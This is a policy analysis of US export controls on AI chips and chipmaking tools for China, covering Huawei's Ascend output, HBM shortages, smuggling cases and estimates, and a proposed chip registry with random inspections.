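CSET researchers had favoured restricting tools before chips, a different order from the one Washington chose. *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) argued that China could build leading fabs only if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands kept selling it the equipment. CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* warned against restricting AI chips first, because the target country would probably invest in its own factories, replace the imports and erode the advantage that had made the controls possible.

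*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021) proposed that the United States and its allies first deny advanced tools to Chinese fabs. If China then remained dependent on imported chips, they should refuse chips to its military, supercomputing centres and human rights abusers, but keep selling to ordinary companies. Khan's reasons were partly commercial, since a broad ban on chip sales could do American firms lasting damage. Private Chinese buyers were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, while Beijing gave its own chip industry about $15 billion a year in subsidies.

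Washington instead restricted tools and chips on the same day, and applied the chip limits to civilian buyers too. Its policy came closer to Khan's only in 2025 and 2026, when it allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200 but kept the tool controls. Beijing turned away most of those chips. This is some evidence against the idea that chip sales keep China dependent, but not a fair test of it, because Chinese companies had already learned from three years of changing bans that American supply was unreliable.

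### Whether the allies followed

Khan wanted joint controls from the start, because Chinese buyers could otherwise buy elsewhere. CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints*, published a few months before the October 2022 rule, also advised against acting alone. It warned that extending US rules to foreign factories would give those factories a reason to remove American technology from their products.

The United States acted alone anyway, and the Netherlands and Japan followed within a year. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) saw this as a model for regulating AI worldwide, in which the United States could adopt an effective policy first and then persuade other influential countries to join.

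This was broadly right about the tool controls. CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* puts the combined market share of American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers at over 90 percent, so three governments can cover most of the market. They have kept EUV machines out of China entirely, but these are also the easiest tools to control because there is only one seller and very few machines, each costing up to nearly $400 million.

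Elsewhere the allies followed late or only in part. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, found that matching controls often came six months after the American ones, or never. The United States routinely exempts Japanese and Dutch companies from its own tool rules, so Chinese fabs could order years' worth of machines from them in the meantime. Many important Japanese suppliers earned well over 40 percent of their revenue in China. ASML could still sell some Chinese fabs a DUV machine good enough to make 7 nm chips.

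The HBM rule shows how much a short delay can weaken an export control. BIS announced the rule on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China between those dates. Huawei's best AI chip of 2025 used eight stacks, so those shipments were enough for 875,000 chips, more than Huawei produced in all of 2025. In this case the fault lay mostly with the US government, which had let the industry know for months what was coming.

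Muehlhauser's expectation, which concerned only the decision to join, therefore held. A safety rule would probably need closer coordination. If a government adopted a chip registry six months late, or left out re-exports, a developer could use the gap to buy everything it needs.

### What Chinese fabs could make

In August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Khan had written in January 2021, when Chinese fabs had got no further than 14 nm, that the loss of EUV would limit them to 7 nm. SMIC had reached that limit quickly but had not passed it, although many people took the phone as proof that the controls had failed.

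It has moved only slightly since. In a September 2026 report on Huawei's prospects, Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep about a twofold lead through 2030.

The controls did much less to limit the number of wafers. Khan had expected strict controls to freeze China's advanced capacity or even shrink it. Patel and colleagues, using what they considered conservative assumptions, put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027. One reason is that governments never adopted the strict controls Khan had in mind, which would have denied China the better DUV machines as well as EUV. Another is that he underestimated the risk of diversion, which he thought was low because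 chipmaking machines fill rooms, break easily and usually need the maker's help to install, and because nobody had diverted one in China before. IAPS reports that Huawei has since used networks of affiliated companies to obtain DUV machines it could not buy openly.

### Huawei's chips from Taiwan

Huawei sells its AI chips under the name Ascend. Patel and colleagues estimate that it shipped 507,000 of them in 2024, mostly the 910B, and 805,000 in 2025, mostly the 910C, which joins two logic dies in one package. These numbers overstate Chinese manufacturing because many of the dies came from Taiwan, where TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies in breach of US controls. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million worth of wafers through an intermediary, Sophgo.

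Huawei's shipments in 2024 and 2025 needed roughly two million dies in total, and the Taiwanese stock could in principle have supplied all of them. SMIC did make some, but Huawei's output in those years is still poor evidence of what Chinese fabs could do, whether it is used to argue that the controls failed or that they worked. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire suspected that SMIC had made few 910Bs and 910Cs, or none.

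The case also counts against Khan's judgement that the United States could control foreign fabs on its own. He had cited TSMC's compliance with the 2020 Huawei rule as proof. TSMC stopped selling to Huawei directly, but it didn't find out who was behind another customer's order.

### Yield, and a weaker chip in 2026

The share of dies that work, known as the yield, is a particular problem for AI chips because they are so large. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one:

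yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI illustrates this with one of Huawei's phone processors, which measures 137 square millimetres. If 70 percent of those dies work, the same process would yield 12 percent working dies at 800 square millimetres. The same formula gives about 18 percent for the 910C's dies, which measure 665 square millimetres each, and about 35 percent for a die of 400 square millimetres. Designers can make some faulty dies usable by switching off the damaged parts, so real yields may be higher, but larger dies still have lower yields.

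This helps explain why Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, is weaker than the 910C. The 950 has about half the processing power of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. McGuire thought the decline might mean that SMIC was struggling. Epoch AI found that Huawei had cut the two logic dies to about 400 square millimetres each, probably to raise yields as it came to depend more on SMIC. On the illustrative numbers above, a wafer yields more than three times as many working dies at the smaller size, and about twice as much total computing power. The two explanations are compatible, since trouble at SMIC would give Huawei a reason to accept a weaker chip that SMIC could make in far greater numbers.

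### The memory shortage

By 2025 memory had become a tighter limit than logic dies, and China's requests in trade talks that year were consistent with this. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese negotiators asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

Chinese firms had collected about 13 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, had barely started making its own. Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend chips, and that without more foreign HBM Huawei could not make even one million chips that year.

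Only the first of these forecasts has held up well. A year later, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese HBM would support about 240,000 Ascend chips in 2026, but that Huawei would make 1.5 million in total. Half of that total is a version of the 950 that probably uses slower, cheaper memory, which CXMT can already make in volume. Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for running leading models on a large scale. Huawei found a use for it by designing the chip for the stage when a model processes a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but less memory speed.

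### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

To estimate Huawei's production for 2026, Epoch AI added up its possible sources of memory and worked out how many chips each could support:

| Memory source | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM from before 2026, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

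Together these chips have the processing power of about 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100s, so Huawei makes a little under 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. The upper end of the uncertainty range is 6 percent. Nine months earlier, McGuire had estimated 4 percent, using assumptions he considered generous to Huawei.

For later years, Epoch AI asked what Huawei could do with Chinese HBM alone. It took SemiAnalysis's estimates of CXMT's HBM capacity, which grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It gave Huawei between 65 and 75 percent of the output, added a smaller Chinese supplier, and allowed five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip. Huawei's disadvantage is then the product of two ratios, how much more usable HBM Nvidia has and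 how much more processing power Nvidia attaches to each gigabyte:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200
2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

If Huawei relied only on Chinese HBM, it would make about 0.5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and about 1 percent in 2028. The memory gap narrows quickly, but rapid improvements in Nvidia's chips offset most of Huawei's gain.

The 1 percent figure is probably a low estimate. It leaves out chips with slower memory, which in 2026 are alone equal to about 1.6 percent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI excluded them because Huawei's published plans through 2029 include no more of them, but Huawei could change its plans if HBM stays scarce. The figure also measures processing power, where Huawei does worst. Measured by memory speed, which matters more for much of the work of running models, Huawei's share in 2028 would be 3.2 percent. Software problems, however, make Huawei's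 chips less useful than these hardware comparisons suggest. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

None of these corrections comes close to closing the gap. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get from Chinese suppliers, it would make only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

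A comparison with Nvidia does not by itself show what the controls achieved, because Huawei would have trailed Nvidia even without them. Patel and colleagues offer a more direct comparison, estimating that Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough HBM for every logic die that Chinese fabs could produce. That is a theoretical maximum, and SMIC's phone-chip customers would have objected. But it is more than three times the number of chips Huawei is now likely to make, and the 910C is stronger than those chips.

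### The data centre at Horinger

Production estimates rely heavily on leaks and company plans. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, instead started from satellite pictures of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. A computer turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units on a roof indicate how much power the machines below can use. They set aside the buildings with few cooling towers, since AI servers run far hotter than ordinary ones, and found four that together could supply 286 megawatts to computers. Water vapour above a tower and blurred fan blades suggested that some of the towers were running.

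They concluded that three of the four were operating in November 2026, with about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. Together, these chips have the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is among the largest AI data centres in China and has about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The satellite evidence supports the power estimate much better than the chip count. Satellite images don't show which chips are in a building, so Cottier and Bye assumed that each building held the chips Huawei was selling about four months before it opened. The study is therefore only a partial check on Epoch AI's production figures, but it shows that Huawei can operate more than 100,000 of its own chips at one site.

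A second site, in Inner Mongolia, may match it. TechNode (2026) reported in September that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950s there, equal to about 81,000 H100s. DeepSeek wants the version with HBM, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 of those in 2026, so the order would take about half of that supply. DeepSeek intends to run its models on the chips and has no current plans to train on them.

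### Why tool controls take years to work

A ban on chipmaking tools takes effect more slowly than a ban on finished chips, which reduces what a buyer can install within months. A fab keeps the machines it already owns, and they work for years. The tool ban begins to matter when the fab wants to expand or move to a finer process, and even then the fab may have spare equipment. CXMT bought years' worth of equipment in 2024 because it expected to be put on the Entity List, though it had still not been listed by September 2025.

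The EUV ban followed this pattern. In 2019 it had almost no effect on China, since no Chinese fab was ready to use such a machine. By 2023 SMIC had advanced far enough to need one. In 2026 the ban is a main reason Huawei's newest chip is half as powerful as a four-year-old Nvidia product. HBM controls work faster because manufacturers use up memory as they make chips, but the stockpile still delayed the controls' full effect from the end of 2024 until 2026.

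It is too early to judge the October 2022 tool controls conclusively. A government's decision to block or release a machine today will mainly affect chips made in the late 2020s. This delay also gives China time to find a replacement for a blocked machine.

### One supply chain or two

Muehlhauser thought one benefit of the tool controls was that they would help preserve a single supply chain, so that a later rule on chip tracking or security features could reach every developer.

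The world still has close to a single supply chain by volume, since Huawei's output in 2026 is small beside Nvidia's and much of it depends on foreign memory. But a safety rule has to cover each large cluster, so total volume is not the best measure. At 30 percent of their theoretical speed, chips equal to 81,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations, the American reporting threshold of 2023, in about seven weeks. Training on Ascend chips is difficult, as DeepSeek found, but if Huawei solves its software problems, the Horinger site alone could train a model above that threshold on chips that no American rule could track or switch off.

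The Chinese supply chain will also grow. Epoch AI worked through an optimistic case for 2030 in which Chinese memory makers raise their HBM capacity eighteenfold from the end of 2026. Huawei would then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year, at least half of what Nvidia is shipping in 2026.

Lithography machines remain the hardest chipmaking tools for China to replace. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. According to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* (2025), the prototype was complete by early 2025 and could generate EUV light, but had not produced a working chip. Asia Times, citing the Reuters report, said the government's target for making chips with the machine was 2028, but insiders considered 2030 more realistic. In September 2026 Epoch AI still expected no usable Chinese EUV machines until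 after 2030. These reports are so far consistent with CSET's 2021 estimate that China would need at least a decade to develop a commercial EUV machine.

Huawei is also looking for ways to do without EUV. According to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026), it has filed patents on self-aligned quadruple patterning, which multiplies the lines printed in one exposure by repeatedly depositing material along their edges and etching. Huawei is betting more heavily on stacking logic dies, which fits more transistors into each square millimetre without shrinking them. It plans to use stacking in phones first and in Ascend chips from 2030. The United States and its allies have left the machines that bond the dies together mostly free of export controls.

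Muehlhauser's expectation has held so far, in that the tool controls have kept the second supply chain small. He did not say how long the effect would last, but on present estimates it should last until about the end of the decade. No government has yet used the single supply chain for the kind of safety rule he had in mind.

### Did the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that broad American controls "turbocharged" China's efforts to stop using American tools. Chinese fabs no longer trusted American suppliers and turned to Chinese, Japanese and European ones. American toolmakers lost revenue that would have paid for research, and the United States could in time lose its lead as a result.

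The usual reply is that Beijing had already decided on self-reliance. Its subsidies were large well before 2022. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, another CSIS study, compares chip tools with electric cars, a technology nobody restricted from export to China. Tesla built a factory in Shanghai, trained local suppliers and now gets more than 95 percent of its parts in China. Chinese firms took over that industry faster than they have taken over chip tools, and the study attributes the difference to the far greater complexity of the tools. On this view, selling chip tools freely to China would not have kept it dependent on foreign suppliers.

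The comparison is good evidence that dependence can disappear without controls, but there are signs that controls did affect Chinese priorities. By Khan's breakdown, 65 percent of an initial $12.7 billion in Chinese chip subsidies went to fabs and only 8 percent to tools and materials. He also wrote in early 2021 that China was not making a comprehensive attempt to develop its own tools for processes of 16 nm and below. Four years later, China had an EUV prototype, and Huawei had its own toolmaker, SiCarrier, which had raised $2.8 billion. Beijing had always wanted its own chips, but it seems to have put much more effort into making the tools after foreign governments began to withhold them.

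The October 2022 rule cannot explain all of that change, because the Dutch refusal of EUV dates from 2019 and the Huawei rule from 2020. Huawei had been recruiting ASML engineers since at least 2020, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*. Controls from 2019 onwards most likely made China try harder but produce less in the meantime. Critics of the controls tend to cite the greater effort, and supporters the lower output.

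Better evidence would come from comparing tools that are about equally hard to make but face different rules. Chinese toolmakers should gain market share fastest where foreign machines are restricted if controls drive self-reliance, but at a similar rate everywhere if Beijing's plans drive it. Machines for bonding stacked dies could provide such a test. Besi, the leading foreign maker of one type, can sell freely to China, and China's share of its sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter, so Chinese fabs still buy foreign machines when they can. But the Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced a rival machine in March 2026. If it takes Besi's customers even though they can still buy from Besi, that would support the view that Beijing meant to replace foreign tools whatever Washington did.

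## Chip smuggling: the forecasts and the record

Chinese companies that could not get enough computing power from Huawei or legal imports could turn to the black market. Much of its supply comes from diversion, in which someone redirects legally sold chips to a forbidden buyer or place. Smuggling is the broader term for any illegal movement of controlled chips into China. Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so every forecast and estimate relies on a few known cases and a lot of guesswork.

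### What Fist and Grunewald expected

In their October 2023 paper for CNAS, Fist and Grunewald guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, and plausibly a few thousand, would reach China illegally that year. They estimated that smugglers with links to China could move thousands to tens of thousands a year if they tried. Their simulations ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year. They treated the top of that range, about 4 percent of the AI chips they expected the world to make in 2025, as the best case for smugglers.

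At the time, independent traders seemed to run most of the smuggling, and the authors saw little sign of sophisticated state-backed networks. They gave three reasons to expect larger and better organised smuggling later. As AI became more powerful, China's government, companies and armed forces would want more chips. The American limits were fixed while chips elsewhere kept improving, so smuggled chips would have a growing advantage over legal ones. There would also be far more controlled chips in the world, and so more chances to divert them.

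The guess for 2023 looks odd beside a number that Fist and two other co-authors had cited four months earlier. Foreign Policy's *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls* (2023) mentioned press reports that 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips were already in China. Some of these may not have been smuggled, because Chinese companies had bought A100s legally until October 2022. They had bought roughly four times the press figure that way, so it is unclear which chips the figure included. If even a quarter of the 40,000 to 50,000 had arrived illegally, the guess for 2023 was too low.

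### The Supermicro case

The largest criminal case involves AI servers that Supermicro, an American company, builds around Nvidia chips. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert these servers to China. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company; a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker.

According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The company claimed to be the end user, but prosecutors allege that most of the servers went on to China. The only minimum value they give is for a few weeks in spring 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth went there. They also accuse the defendants of setting out thousands of non-working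 replicas to deceive Supermicro's own auditors. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that $2.5 billion would have bought about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, with the combined computing power of 141,000 H100s.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The manager was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro itself (Fortune, 2026).

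Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not show how much of the $2.5 billion in servers reached China. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, gives a circumstantial reason to think that much of it did. The buyer was reportedly a little-known Bangkok company. Running that many servers would have taken more than 100 megawatts, and all of Thailand's data centres together had only a few hundred.

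### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought even more Nvidia hardware, but the evidence that it smuggled any is weaker. Between 2023 and November 2025 it imported at least 136,000 chips worth at least $4.6 billion. It rented chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. US officials suspect that some of its other chips physically went to China.

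Their suspicion rests largely on Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed in late 2025, which the US government requested. Nvidia found about 86,000 of the chips but could not find the other 50,000. It told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had checked more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it has not said how many it found there. Megaspeed denies any smuggling.

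Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the licences Washington began offering in December 2025. If the missing chips went to China, one company moved more chips there illegally than Nvidia had delivered under those licences.

The Justice Department took over the investigation from the Commerce Department. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before House and Senate committees in early December 2026. *Nvidia CEO faces fresh questions over chip diversion ahead of Senate testimony* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported new Justice Department subpoenas just before the Senate hearing.

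Two further reports would make the case more serious if prosecutors confirm them. Haslam (2026), in *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China*, described racks of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, at a Chinese data centre with ties to Alice Huang. The Information, citing two anonymous sources who know her, reported that she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China. That is more than the roughly 157,000 chips in all the cases Epoch AI collected through 2025. It is unclear how many of the 240,000 chips Megaspeed had bought.

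### Singapore and the smaller cases

Singapore arrested three people in early 2025 on suspicion of diverting AI servers worth $390 million, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). The charges are for fraud, so a conviction would not necessarily prove that the servers reached China. The chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. Epoch AI attributes $250 million worth of chips to Aperia and $140 million to another case, which add up to the same $390 million.

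The quantities in confirmed cases are much smaller. In one US case, against the company Hao Global, a plea deal supports the conclusion that 1,776 H100s reached China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade and procurement records for explicitly named chips. It found 50 diverted shipments worth a total of $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025, and 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought. C4ADS considers this almost certainly an undercount, since few smugglers would describe their goods accurately on a customs form. Still, any total in the billions of dollars depends on unproven allegations, extrapolation, or both.

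### Estimates of the total

Fist and Grunewald returned to the question in June 2025, with a median estimate that smugglers had brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. They simulated two routes, one in which shell companies bought small lots from resellers and another in which front companies posing as cloud providers bought large quantities. They ran the simulation many times, drawing the uncertain numbers at random, to get a range of totals. Their median estimate was that smuggled chips made up about 10 percent of the training compute China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 percent.

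CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock that sellers claimed to have implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Sellers have reasons to exaggerate, and several may advertise the same goods. CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI published a larger estimate in April 2026, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025 and a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It based this figure on two estimates of the same flow, one from chips leaving legal supply chains and one from chips for sale in China.

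The estimate of diversion starts with known cases and scales them up to allow for smuggling that nobody has detected:

total smuggled = (alleged compute × share that really reached China) ÷ share of smuggling detected

The cases that Epoch AI listed add up to about 282,000 H100e. Supermicro accounts for 141,000, and Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of this reached China, so three quarters is a reasonable middle value. Megaspeed's missing chips account for 111,000, and Epoch AI allows for anything from none to all of them, so a middle value is half. With the remaining 30,000 from smaller cases, that makes about 191,000. Taking off another fifth for inaccurate reports leaves about 153,000 H100e, and the total then depends on the detection rate:

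| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.53 million |
| 25 percent | 612,000 |
| 80 percent | 191,000 |

This short calculation comes close to Epoch AI's full simulation, which gave a median of 530,000 and an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. With the same evidence, assuming a 10 percent detection rate gives a total eight times higher than assuming 80 percent. Epoch AI puts the upper end of the detection rate at 80 percent in its main text but 60 percent in a note. At 60 percent, the example would give 255,000.

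Epoch AI based its central estimate of about 25 percent partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch thought these were better comparisons than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments. That seems plausible for large companies that leave invoices and customs records, but less so for a trader who brings in a few chips at a time.

The other estimate starts with sellers in China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each sold in a year, then allowed for chips that buyers imported without a vendor. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. For example, 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each would have sold 120,000. Epoch AI thought that about 82 percent of smuggled chips passed through such vendors, which would bring the total to about 146,000. For 2024 and 2025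 together, this method gave a median of 700,000 H100e.

Epoch AI then averaged the results of the two methods, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. The combined median is nonetheless closer to the resale estimate, because both methods allow a small chance of very large totals and averaging them raises the middle of the distribution. Averaging also narrowed the interval, which would be justified if the errors in the two estimates were unrelated. But five cases appear in both sets of evidence, so the interval should probably be wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

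| Year | Estimate by | Chips, median | 90 percent interval | H100e, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 | 17,000–772,000 | 103,000 |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 | 66,000–440,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 123,000–388,000 | 312,000 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 | 110,000–751,000 | 480,000 |

The three organisations' estimates differ more on computing power than on the number of chips, because Epoch AI assumed that smugglers handled newer chips. It estimated that roughly half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. The general agreement among the estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI based much of its resale estimate on the CNAS method.

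### What customs records add

Trade statistics are a way to check for smuggling without relying on informants or indictments. Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, so an importer has less reason to hide a server from Chinese customs than an exporter has to hide it from officials elsewhere. If smuggling is common, China should record more imports than its trading partners record exports to it.

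A September 2026 Epoch AI analysis, summarised in its *Geopolitics of AI*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the ratio of price to computing power in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling. Some of the difference may be innocent, since two countries rarely record the same trade in the same way. Epoch AI says only that the data are consistent with smuggling on this scale.

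SemiAnalysis has published a much higher figure. Its article *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 12 November 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. The figure, which became familiar through news coverage in December, excludes chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. At about 10 kilowatts per eight-chip H100 server, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H100s. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted the figure to as many as 1.5 million chips, which implies one kilowatt per chip.

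The figure comes from a model that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, so outsiders cannot easily check it. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published on 4 December, provides some supporting trade data. China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of this gap arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it went next. A server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia therefore counts as Taiwanese in China's statistics, whether or not the trade was legal. The H200s that Nvidia shipped to China under licence, which had to pass through the United States, would also add to the gap.

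Prices are better evidence. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is typical of AI servers and far too high for ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues put the value of this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. If they are right, smuggling grew quickly that year. In April, Epoch AI had thought it might decline, because American rules had loosened and investigators had disrupted several large operations.

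### Nvidia's position

For years Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting Nvidia's chips to China. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026) contrasted that certainty with his answers to the House committees on 1 December, in many of which he said he did not know or could not remember. The Republican chair of one committee said afterwards Huang had "recanted" his view that there had been little or no smuggling (Curi, *Willful blindness*, 2026).

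Two days later, Huang was more direct, telling the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, he maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and said he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He added that no company could stop smuggling on its own.

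This defence depends on what Nvidia knew. Gioino (2026) reported in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that a Republican senator had demanded the letters in which the Commerce Department may have warned the company. If those letters named Megaspeed and predated Nvidia's later sales to it, the defence would be much harder to sustain.

Nvidia has not published its own estimate of total smuggling. In October 2026, after reports of banned B300 chips in the network of the state-owned company China Telecom, it called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That description is defensible relative to the size of Nvidia's business. The Supermicro case involved $2.5 billion over two years, while Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion in a single quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate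 for all smuggling is also only about 3 percent of the world's AI compute.

Epoch AI estimates that the same quantity was roughly a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025. It is just under a quarter of ChinaTalk's broader total for China of 2.8 million H100e, which includes chips Chinese companies use remotely. These shares are the better measure of how much smuggling matters, because the controls were meant to limit China's computing power.

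### Which forecasts held

The guess that hundreds to low thousands of chips were smuggled in 2023 is still hard to check, because later estimates cover only 2024 onward and the press figure of 40,000 to 50,000 chips may include legal purchases. Prosecutors say the Supermicro scheme started around October 2023, the month the CNAS paper appeared, so the scheme's sales would have added little to that year's total.

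The forecast of thousands to tens of thousands of smuggled chips a year was almost certainly too low for 2025, because the ranges from ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both begin above 100,000. It could still be right for 2024, since the low ends of both estimates for that year are below 100,000. Fist and Grunewald had assumed that BIS would have roughly the same resources for enforcement. By their own later account, its enforcement budget shrank in real terms, which would have helped smugglers somewhat, but probably not enough to explain the error.

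Their simulated upper bound, which they regarded as the best case for smugglers, seems to have been much closer to what happened. It was hundreds of thousands of chips a year, which is the right order of magnitude for 2025. Their expected ceiling of 4 percent of world output is also close to Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips made up 3 percent of all AI compute, although the 4 percent is a share of one year's chips and the 3 percent is a share of accumulated computing power.

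The forecasters' reasons for expecting smuggling to grow were mostly sound. Demand rose, the supply of controlled chips grew, and smugglers moved to Blackwells as those chips pulled further ahead of anything China could buy legally. Washington added to the incentive in April 2025 by restricting the H20, which widened the gap between legal and smuggled chips. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion worth of smuggled AI chips reached China in the roughly three months after the restriction.

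The authors also anticipated how the largest cases would work. They warned that big orders were a likely source of diversion and proposed stricter checks on the customers who placed them. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for almost nine tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of cases. In each, a single company allegedly bought more chips than independent traders could have handled. Smuggling did become better organised, as the authors had expected, but most of the public evidence suggests that the companies were seeking profit and does not establish that the Chinese state directed them.

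Fist and Grunewald had hoped that a registry and random inspections would limit smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range for 2025 is more than a hundred times that target. But in June 2025 Fist and Grunewald were still urging BIS to create a way to track exported chips, so the gap is not evidence against the measures they proposed.

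## Tracking chips: registries, inspections and location checks

An AI chip may pass from its designer to a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before anyone uses it, and someone could divert it at each sale. In 2023 BIS had no reliable way of knowing where exported chips were supposed to be after those sales, so it was unlikely to notice when some were missing. Fist and Grunewald designed their proposals to address this problem.

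### The scheme of October 2023

Under a proposal in a paper for CNAS, exporters would report every controlled chip to a central registry, under a licence that BIS would normally approve. Owners would report any chip that they resold, lost or destroyed. Every two weeks, BIS would pick chips from the registry at random and order their owners to produce them by a deadline too short for anyone to fetch a chip from China. To save money, an owner could mail the chip to one of about 30 US Commercial Service offices around the world. Staff there would check its identity number, look for signs of tampering and examine the postal receipt, then send it back within a day or two.

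The scheme would barely disrupt data centres. It would remove one chip in 2,000 each year, and by the proposal's estimate around 100 in 2,000 would fail and need replacing anyway.

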